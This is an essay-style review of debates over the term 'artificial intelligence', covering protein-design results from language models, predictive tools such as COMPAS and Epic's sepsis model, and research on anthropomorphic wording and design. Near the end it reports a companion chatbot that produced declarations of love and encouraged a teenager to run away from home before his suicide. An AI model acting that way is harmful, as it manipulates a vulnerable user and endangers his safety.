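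In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans took a related view, describing large models as cultural and social technologies that, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, summarises what many buyers and sellers know, yet people don't suppose that the price thinks. Economists and sociologists can use this account to study questions such as who gains when a summary replaces its sources. Because the account covers only large models, adopting it would split up the category of "artificial intelligence" rather than rename it. It also fits models trained only on human writing better than those that have been through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked.

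### A language model that designs proteins

Bender objects that the common name suggests one technology that can fold proteins, play chess, translate and chat, when "these are all separate systems", each purpose-built even if some share components. That description fit AlphaGo, which could only play Go. It was already doubtful for language models when she wrote it in January 2026, since the same chatbot can translate a letter and write a program. In November OpenAI reported that its language models could do work in biology, a field for which she had listed a separate kind of system.

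A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Many drugs work by binding, or sticking, to a particular spot on a protein. To design a small protein that binds to a target, researchers typically use one specialised program to propose a shape, another to choose amino acids that should fold into it, and a third to predict which candidates are worth making.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that design protein shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing general-purpose code. For one target, the human protein IL-7Rα, the model proposed how a designed protein might fit against it, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit. In the main laboratory test, a partner company, Onava, made 322 of GPT-6.2's designs and tested them against IL-7Rα and four other human proteins. Faisal (2026)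 reported in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of the designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

Specialised models contributed to that result by supplying the amino-acid sequences and choosing which candidates to test, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article adds that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing protein shapes, reported a success rate of 19%. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that 18 of the 35 hits were for a single protein, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA.

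The models did better when they started from existing molecules. Onava tested 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of them (70%) bound. On MotifBench, a computer test of how well models design proteins around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Laboratory work has yet to confirm the MotifBench scores.

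This refutes the claim that the systems are all separate and purpose-built. The same family of models writes essays, fixes software and designs proteins that bind to their targets. Bender's defenders could fairly point out that the code that works out a protein's geometry is still purpose-built, although a language model now writes it. But one system can still do each of these jobs, which she denied. Other developers besides OpenAI are also trying to merge the tools. *AMix-2* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, describes one model that handles both protein sequences and ordinary text, in place of a separate model for each task.

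The result does not refute Bender's point about borrowed credit. oaoage reports that the GPT-6 models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the protein task on Bender's list. Yet GPT-6.2 scored 93% on fitting small molecules to proteins, where DiffDock-L, a specialised program, scored 50%. If success doesn't transfer reliably between two protein tasks within one model, it doesn't transfer from proteins to faces. A company could build a "criminality" detector on GPT-6 and truthfully advertise that the same model designs proteins, but this would be no evidence that faces reveal crimes. General-purpose models therefore make this kind of inflation easier, because the seller no longer has to conflate two separate systems.

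OpenAI slightly overstated its result. The title of its preprint describes a "universal foundation model" that goes "beyond specialized models", but specialised models filled two of the steps in its main laboratory test. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Anthropic's model one set of general instructions for running a design project, with no sequence or binding site specified for any target, and had it operate the specialised programs itself. Adaptyv Bio tested the designs and found that 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) bound. The two companies' models can't be ranked by these tests because the targets differed. In this arrangement, a language model runs Bender's separate systems rather than replacing them.

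The IL-7Rα design also shows where Tucker's fourth rule goes wrong. No person worked out how those two proteins might fit together, although people at OpenAI built the model and set it the task, and the company is responsible for what it publishes. Crediting an engineer with the idea would be less accurate than crediting the model, and her first rule calls for accuracy.

### Why laws and research fields keep the word

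Bender accepts that "artificial intelligence" names a research field, with its own journals and with conferences that go back to 1969. A field can hold together without a sharp definition. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recalls that Minsky called "intelligence" a suitcase word, which people pack with many different processes. But Sinha also turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a word such as "game" can group things through overlapping similarities, without one feature common to all of them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove has analysed privacy in this way, and courts protect privacy without a one-line definition of it. Bender is right that nobody has defined AI well, but that by itself is a weak reason to give up the word.

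Lawmakers have a practical reason to keep a broad term, because a law that named only the products of 2022 would miss those of 2026. But a loose term also causes trouble. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* cites the European Commission's White Paper on AI, which described AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power, a description that covers most software. The EU's later AI Act handles this problem fairly well. It defines an "AI system" broadly, then attaches most of its duties to particular uses. For example, it bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits, and that ban applies regardless of the benefits of other systems called AI, such as AlphaFold.

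The Consumer Federation of America (2025) advises lawmakers to use "automated systems" as the umbrella term and to name the specific technology, such as spam filtering, fingerprint recognition or software that claims to read emotions. "Automated systems" is deliberately less glamorous than "artificial intelligence". It is also broader, since it includes machines such as lifts, so a legislator who adopted it would need the specific names even more.

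### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial" with "the much more accurate term 'super'". He objected that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake (Nwafor, 2026, *UNGA*). The White House had already polled the public on social media about possible names (Jira, 2026, *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'*). Most critics of the term "artificial intelligence" object to "intelligence" rather than "artificial".

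In the speech, Trump also rejected international supervision of the technology, which he called a "globalist scheme". RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) quotes him giving a marketing reason for the new name, "It sounds much better."

The claim to accuracy is easier to test, because "superintelligence" already had a meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a 2014 book, where it meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Some current systems exceed people at particular tasks, which falls short of that definition. If the word were applied to everything that government documents now call AI, it would also cover spam filters and benefits software, and would make them sound even more capable than "artificial intelligence" does. A president cannot reword statutes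 in a speech, so American officials may end up reading "artificial intelligence" in the law and writing "super intelligence" in the guidance on how to apply it.

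## Why critics separate predictive AI from generative AI

Some critics would keep the term "AI" but distinguish between the technologies it covers. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. After a breakthrough in rocketry, people there call car dealers to ask for the faster model. They also argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, with one side thinking of bicycles and the other of trucks.

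Narayanan and Kapoor's book mainly distinguishes generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, from predictive AI, which forecasts an outcome for a person or case, such as reoffending or illness, to guide a decision. In 2024 they called the progress of generative AI "genuine and remarkable", though they thought the products immature, unreliable and prone to misuse. Predictive AI, they wrote, "often does not work at all". Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes a stronger passage, which says that predictive AI "will likely never work, because of the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior". On this view, overselling a chatbot exaggerates the abilities of a product that works to some degree, while a product sold to forecast which job applicants will do well may not work at all.

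The two terms describe tasks, and one model can do both. A language model is generative AI when it drafts a letter and predictive AI when a bank uses it to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. Mistakes are also easier to catch in a draft, which the user can read and discard. In one of the book's examples of prediction, software estimated that an 85-year-old American would be ready to leave care in 17 days. Her insurance payments stopped after 17 days, although she was still in severe pain and could not push a walker without help.

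### Why forecasts about individuals go wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest version of the argument with two colleagues in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines software that uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and guide a decision about that person. This definition excludes software that picks areas for police patrols, because it makes no decision about individuals, and programs that apply hand-written welfare rules. The researchers found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants for the risk of reoffending, and tools for lending, hiring and child protection.

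The first problem with predictive AI is the choice of what to predict. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so developers train their tools on arrests. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, residents are more likely to be arrested for the same conduct, and a tool that forecasts arrests accurately will overstate how much crime they commit. Employers have a similar problem because hiring tools use sales figures, a year's retention or clients' ratings in place of job performance.

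A decision based on a prediction can change the outcome. A judge who sets high bail because of a risk score may make the defendant more likely to reoffend, and a lender who charges a risky borrower more may make default more likely. Past decisions also distort the data. One hospital algorithm learned that patients with asthma were less likely to need readmission. Doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk, so a hospital that gave them less care because of the forecast would have taken away the treatment that made it true. Even a correct forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. For example, extra tutoring won't help a college keep a student who is likely to leave because she is moving to another city.

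Predictive tools are also used on populations that differ from the ones they were trained on. Developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System from a small sample of defendants in Ohio, and courts elsewhere in the United States adopted it. Another tool was built from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions, but violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common in some of the places that use it as in that data, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. Populations also change over time. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused alerts from its sepsis prediction tool in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many.

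Finally, the data that predictive tools use leave out much of a person's life. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three defendants of the same age who have the same number of past offences and the same number of relatives with criminal records. One is deeply remorseful, another was arrested by mistake, and the third is eager to finish the crime. A tool that has only their age, past offences and family records must give all three the same score.

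Wang and colleagues raise three further objections. The first is that people adapt to whatever a tool measures, as applicants do when they fill a CV with words from the job advertisement. The second is that people a tool misjudges need an explanation and an appeal, and providing these properly would use up much of the money automation saves. In the Netherlands, an automated system helped officials wrongly accuse about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the government eventually resigned. The third is that engineers cannot remove some differences in how often a tool misjudges people from different groups.

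This last objection is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose police will rearrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 32 of the 100 in another. A tool treats the groups alike in one sense if, in both, police later rearrest four in five of the people it flags and one in five of the rest. To achieve this, it has to flag 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested, or 20%, and 4 of the 68 in the second, or about 6%.

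ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS passes other statistical tests of fairness. Someone has to make the political choice of which kind of equality matters most.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to answer all seven objections before anyone uses them. That is a reasonable burden for the seller of a tool that can keep someone in jail. Their claim that technical fixes cannot deal with the objections is less well supported. They graded the evidence for each objection in each of their eight cases, and every grade for a life-insurance tool was "partial or circumstantial", which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy.

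### Tests on families and defendants

The best-known test of how well life outcomes can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study that followed children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000 and deliberately included a large share of unmarried mothers. Hundreds of researchers received data from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction, while the organisers withheld the answers. The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for guessing the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only modestly better than a linear regression on four variables chosen by an expert.

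The six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Salganik, used the same study to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and the teenager's height (0.62). But for height, a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the chosen model.

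These were six-year forecasts, made with standard methods and data on 2,121 families, half of the sample. The team is keeping the other half for a final check. Welfare agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead and have records on many more people, which could make their tools more accurate. But they usually know less about each person, and their tools must make predictions for a later period than the training data covers.

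Simple methods also predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people with little or no expertise in criminal justice short descriptions of defendants and asked who would reoffend. They were right about two times in three, as COMPAS was. A formula using only the defendant's age and number of past convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor describe criminal risk tools as only slightly more accurate than random guessing. That is a little harsh given COMPAS's accuracy, but its extra inputs added almost nothing.

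Developers' own accuracy figures can mislead because of data leakage, in which a model is trained or tested using information it would not have when making a real forecast. For example, a developer might choose the most useful variables by looking at the whole dataset, including the test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. When they corrected the errors in studies that forecast civil wars, the complex models no longer did substantially better than much older and simpler ones.

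### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for hospital records, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Wang and colleagues. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, which found an AUC of 0.63. They called this "substantially worse" than Epic's figure, as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

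Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 181 stays, 22 of which involved sepsis, and missed the other 44 cases, so staff had to answer about eight alerts to find one case. In 17 of the 22 cases, doctors gave antibiotics in time anyway, so the model caught only about five patients per 1,000 stays whose treatment was late. It classified about 80% of stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

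Epic's figure differed from Michigan's partly because Epic used a stand-in for sepsis as its outcome. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, Epic defined sepsis by treatment and care, while the Michigan team used diagnostic criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but said its definition was imprecise because it relied on billing codes. The model also used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already. Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests.

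Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites.

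| Per 1,000 stays or visits | First version, Michigan, 2018–19 | Second version, Michigan, 2024–25 | Second version, Emory, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 | 41 | 35 |
| Cases caught | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Cases missed | 44 | 16 | 14 |
| False alerts | 159 | about 160 | about 60 |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The two studies defined sepsis differently, and Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores for them are unreliable. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Still, the new version is clearly better than the old one, but its false alerts remain a heavy burden. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

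The improvement in Epic's sepsis model suggests that the flaws of predictive tools can be fixed. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about human behaviour, because the model predicts an illness. For the same reason, the first version was good evidence of overselling but weak evidence that lives are unpredictable.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have since asked whether language models, which learn a great deal about how lives usually go, can predict individuals better. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tests how well four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models captured broad patterns, such as the link with income, but were less accurate than ordinary regression. They made their largest errors on the least satisfied people, whom a support service would most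 want to find. The models were small even for their time and are now old.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used official records on about six million people, and others used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

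The best entry using the official records scored 0.59 with an established method that combines many decision trees. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have one did. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.57. The best survey model scored 0.76, and much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64, higher than most of the 69 survey entries.

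Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error is due to chance. They simulated people and gave the model their exact age, partnership and intentions, but left the month of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. The highest possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the assumptions, so luck in reproduction explains only part of the shortfall. More records would probably not close the gap, because adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains. The contest took place in 2024, so a current language model might do better.

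*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a language model from the French company Mistral on the life histories of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey, with each event written out in words. Given someone's history up to a random point, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age when it happened in 35.3% of cases, against 15.0% for the best standard method. This is good evidence that a language model's general knowledge of lives can help predict them.

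Most of the gain was in timing. For the type of event alone, the scores were 61.6% and 58.2%. Some events also follow almost automatically from others, as the end of military service follows its start. Predicting the next event in a life history is easier than predicting whether a particular person will do a particular thing within a fixed period, which is what a court or employer wants to know. Even so, the result makes the claim "will likely never work" seem too confident.

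### Imperfect tools and imperfect people

The usual reply to these criticisms is that people forecast badly too. Judges, doctors and recruiters also rely on proxies, misjudge unfamiliar groups and lack information. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that tools appeal partly because they are consistent. Narayanan says that, as far as he knows, no seller of AI tools for screening job applicants has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. One video tool gave a candidate much higher scores after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. But he also says that traditional interviews are "not very effective either".

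The reply sets the right standard. A tool that is wrong a third of the time is worth having if the people it would replace are wrong more often and its errors do no worse harm. But studies often don't make that comparison. Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS with members of the public, who may be better or worse at the task than judges. The newer sepsis study comes closer because it compares the timing of alerts with what clinicians did. When the second version of Epic's tool correctly raised an alert, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the warnings saved lives.

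The reply is also at least as good an argument for simple rules as for AI. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that well-designed formulas, which a clerk can work out by hand, are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than regressions and chose the regressions because people could interpret them. If a formula with two inputs does nearly as well as COMPAS, a court can have a consistent rule without buying COMPAS, and a defendant can check the calculation.

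When nobody can predict outcomes well, Wang and colleagues suggest allocating things like college places or research grants by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They doubt that a lottery would suit bail, where equal treatment matters more, and would rather help defendants get to court than punish them because they are predicted not to turn up.

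## Describing and designing machines as if they were people

People are much more likely to mistake a chatbot for a person than to make that mistake about a formula for setting bail. This is partly because engineers and journalists write that a model "thinks" or "hallucinates", and partly because companies give chatbots a name, a voice and the word "I". Critics usually object to both the wording and the design, but experiments so far suggest that the design has more influence.

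### A product description without human verbs

Google describes AI agents as software that pursues goals and completes tasks for its users. It says agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and can make decisions, learn and adapt with some independence. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) quote this passage in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* and describe an agent more plainly as a loop that generates text and calls tools.

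Rewritten to follow their account, Google's passage might read: "The user types in a task. The software generates text, runs any commands in that text on connected tools such as a web browser, saves the results and adds them to the next prompt. It repeats this until it meets a stopping condition the developer set."

The rewrite makes clear that "memory" means saved text and that the developer, who does not appear in Google's version, decides when the software stops. "Learn" is misleading because, as Lin explains, a model's weights stay fixed once training ends. An agent that does better on Tuesday because of notes from Monday has a better prompt but the same network.

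But the rewrite also omits that nobody writes out the steps in advance, which buyers need to know. If a user wants a refund, an agent may try one web page, hit an error and go to another, and "planning" and "decisions" convey this fairly well. The plain version applies equally to a program that finishes a day's programming work and one that fails at the first command. Google's version gives no success rate either, and "reasoning" encourages readers to assume a high one. A better description would keep a verb like "chooses" and state which tasks the agent completes, how often, and what it can do without a person's approval.

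LaCroix and colleagues think "agentic AI" is mostly a new label for old designs, since programs that act in loops existed long before language models. The loop is old, but one that fails with a weak model can do useful work with a strong one, and that difference deserves some kind of name.

Verbs that describe human actions are also hard to avoid. Freire and colleagues point out that the grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Removing every such verb would make sentences very clumsy, so it makes more sense to ask which verbs do harm.

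### Words with a technical and an everyday meaning

LaCroix and colleagues worry most about words that sound grander to the public than what engineers mean by them. They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word in a way that evokes its familiar meaning. If someone objects, the speaker can retreat to the technical definition.

One of their examples is the paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues leave open in the text whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", but state in the title that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". "Alignment" similarly suggests moral harmony between machines and humanity, but engineers usually mean that they have tuned a model to fit people's ratings or a set of constraints.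 LaCroix and colleagues add that programmers would once have called unintended behaviour a bug, which points to a mistake by whoever wrote the software, whereas "misalignment" points to the machine's values.

As LaCroix and colleagues define it, glosslighting requires no intent to mislead. A word need only be ambiguous, different audiences need only understand it differently, and institutions need only reward the more exciting reading. This makes the charge hard to rebut. Physicists also use "work" in a technical sense, and nobody suspects them of misleading people. LaCroix and colleagues would answer, fairly, that physicists gain nothing from the confusion, but a close reading of the wording can't establish how listeners understand it.

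"Reasoning" is also a harder case than "hallucination". If working through a problem in steps helps a program get the right answer more often, much of the word's everyday meaning applies. But the word also implies that the written steps are a complete record of how the program reached its answer, which may not be true.

Placani treats anthropomorphism as both a fallacy and a form of hype, and argues that it distorts judgments about responsibility. For example, after an American attack killed more than 120 children at an Iranian school in 2026, reporters discussed whether to blame Claude, Anthropic's model. Kevin T. Baker, quoted by Salvaggio (2026) in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, objected that the phrase "AI error" made the killings sound like something better software could have prevented, although American forces had carried out the attack in a war that people had chosen to fight.

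### When a program "knows" something

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London examines the word "know" through an example. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program, and gets the same answer. It would be natural to say that both knew.

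Shanahan compares how a person, Bob, and a language model, BOT, answer when Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda. Bob understands that Alice asked the question, has a good idea of what she wants to know, and expects his answer to affect what she believes. He could also check it on a map. BOT has a hidden prompt that sets up a conversation between a user and a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and it predicts the words that come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone may know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", for example, but it makes no sense to say they know that twinkle twinkle little.

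He does not want to ban everyday talk of machines as if they were people. Saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed does no harm, because nobody urges the watch to get it right next time. Language models are trickier because users can urge them, and addressing them as thinkers can help. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on reasoning tasks.

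In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that he had meant only that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for chatbots. He complained that readers had taken him to mean that a chatbot is just a next-word predictor and could never have beliefs. He wrote that the word originally belongs to situations such as one person asking whether a pot is full of water and another going over, looking in and reporting back, which a simple chatbot cannot do. He thinks caution becomes less necessary as developers build systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot.

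Agents in 2026 do several of these things. When a coding agent runs a test that fails and then corrects its earlier report that the bug was gone, it does something fairly close to looking into the pot. Shanahan's caveats therefore apply less to what such an agent reports about the code than to what a chatbot writes about itself. In a passage Salvaggio quotes, Margaret Mitchell gives the example of a model that can tell a user how much it loves camping although it has never been camping.

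### Experiments on wording

Lin cites research showing that computer science papers increasingly describe machines in human terms and that news coverage amplifies this language. In 2024, Myra Cheng and colleagues published AnthroScore, a tool for measuring such language. Lin also cites nationally representative studies that link the metaphors people use for AI with how much they trust and adopt it. The direction of influence is unclear, since people who already trust a chatbot may choose a friendlier metaphor for it.

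Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether human-like wording changes how people see AI, as critics suppose. They recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 responses from those who passed a reading test. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Some readers saw recommendation systems described as "smart engines" and others as sets of algorithms that companies use, which makes clear that companies are doing the influencing.

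A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, so the researchers could check whether a single sitting can change opinions at all. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions that gave 13 measures of opinion, covering who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

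Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect.

| Comparison | Measures with evidence of an effect | Measures with evidence of little or no effect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the catastrophe articles | 2 | 3 | 8 |
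| Human-like or plain wording, language models | 1 (weak) | 7 | 5 |
| Human-like or plain wording, recommendation systems | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Human-like or plain wording, both combined | 0 | 12 | 1 |

The catastrophe articles made readers think worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and reduced their confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The choice between human-like and plain wording made almost no difference on any measure. The researchers also counted human-like phrases in short descriptions that participants wrote before and after reading. The catastrophe articles seemed to increase the number of these phrases. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, though the Bayes factor they give is only 2.7.

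This is the best test so far of the critics' claim about wording, and the result goes against them. But the catastrophe articles clearly shifted only two of the 13 measures, and blame was not one of them, so the experiment did not show that one sitting could change readers' views on responsibility, which is central to the critics' case. It also did not test whether people would act on a chatbot's advice. And by 2026 most Americans had read about machines that "think" for years, so eight pages without the word is little exposure to the alternative.

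Earlier work found much the same. According to Hou and colleagues, a 2024 study by Nanna Inie, Bender and two others found that human-like descriptions did not affect participants' trust in an AI system. A 2025 study of labels for AI in cars, which compared "trustworthy" with "reliable", also found no overall effect. Both studies suggested that results may depend on the technology and the wording. Bender still objects to the vocabulary, and in February 2026 she, Inie and Peter Zukerman published an article in favour of more accurate names. Accuracy is a good reason to choose a word even if it doesn't change readers' opinions, but the experiments weaken the stronger claim that the vocabulary is responsible for the public's inflated view of AI.

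### Voices, hesitations and the word "I"

A system's own output can also make it seem human, and people have less time to think about such cues during a conversation. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) reviews these cues. Listeners infer a speaker's age, weight and personality from a voice alone. Google built human hesitations such as "um" into Duplex, its 2018 system for making phone calls, which led users to believe that they were talking to a person. In one study that the paper cites, crowd-workers judged 20 to 30% of utterances from nine dialogue systems impossible for a machine, such as claims to have eaten something. In another, from 2021, research systems and commercial voice assistants usually did not answer truthfully when asked whether they were human.

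Those systems predate ChatGPT, whose developers dealt with the most blatant claims but kept the first person. In one example in *Mirages*, a user asks a chatbot whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. It replies, "As an AI language model, I don't have a physical form", then adds, "I understand that many people enjoy" the sensation. Abercrombie and colleagues rewrite the reply to say that "generative language models" have no physical form and that "the data used to develop this model suggests" that many people enjoy the sun. The new version loses nothing useful and shows the user where the claim about people comes from.

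Other cues involve a trade-off. A chatbot that always sounds certain leads people to overestimate its accuracy, so developers train models to use phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Abercrombie and colleagues note that such hedges also make the system seem more human. A warning that keeps someone from acting on a wrong medical answer is worth making the system seem slightly more human. Critics have also objected to ChatGPT's habit of displaying its answer word by word, as though it were thinking. The display is partly accurate, because the model does produce its text one token at a time.

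The evidence that design affects trust is stronger than the evidence that wording does, but it is not uniform. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, summarises two earlier experiments. Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features. Manisha Natarajan and Matthew Gombolay found that anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of whether people trusted a robot and complied with it. Lin cites studies in which human-like cues in an interface changed people's judgments of accuracy and risk.

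A cross-country experiment complicates this. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) measured trust through a game as well as through what people reported. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI system. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI then returned some, all or none of the tripled amount. Participants kept the points they hadn't sent, plus any the AI returned. They knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. Anyone who took that literally would have sent nothing, so each point sent was a sign of trust. Human-like design made people see the system as more human, but its effects on trust and engagement varied around the world, so neither designers nor critics can assume that a friendlier chatbot will win trust in every country.

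### Companion chatbots and the law

Companies have good commercial reasons to make software seem human. Abercrombie and colleagues cite research showing that human-like features increase engagement and satisfaction, and that users share things about themselves when a program does the same, even if what the program says about "itself" is obviously false. They also cite the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who proposed that lonely people are more prone to anthropomorphise because they need social contact. Demand for Replika, a companion chatbot, rose in 2020 while the pandemic isolated people. Such products may therefore attract the people they affect most.

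In 2023 Sewell Setzer III, an American teenager, set up a chatbot on Character.AI modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. The Ethics Centre's *Machine without a ghost* recounts that over several months the exchanges became obsessive and intimate, and that the chatbot produced declarations of love and encouraged him to run away from home. He took his own life in early 2024, and his parents blame the company for manipulating him. One case can't show how often companion chatbots cause harm, but a company can decide whether its software writes declarations of love to teenagers.

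The first laws dealt with deception about whether people were talking to a machine. California's 2018 law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence an election. This protects somebody who takes a phone call from a system like Duplex. Disclosure would have given Setzer no new information, because he had created the chatbot himself. Freire and colleagues argue that people may respond to a computer as a mind even when they know it is a computer, which they call "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. If they are right, disclosure is a weak remedy for companion products, and rules need to cover what the software does in the conversation. California has since added rules for human-like chatbots, and China has drawn up its own.

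Concern has also come from inside the industry. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, warned about AI that seems conscious. Like the experiments on design, his warning concerns the impression a product creates, which a developer can act on without settling whether any machine could be conscious.

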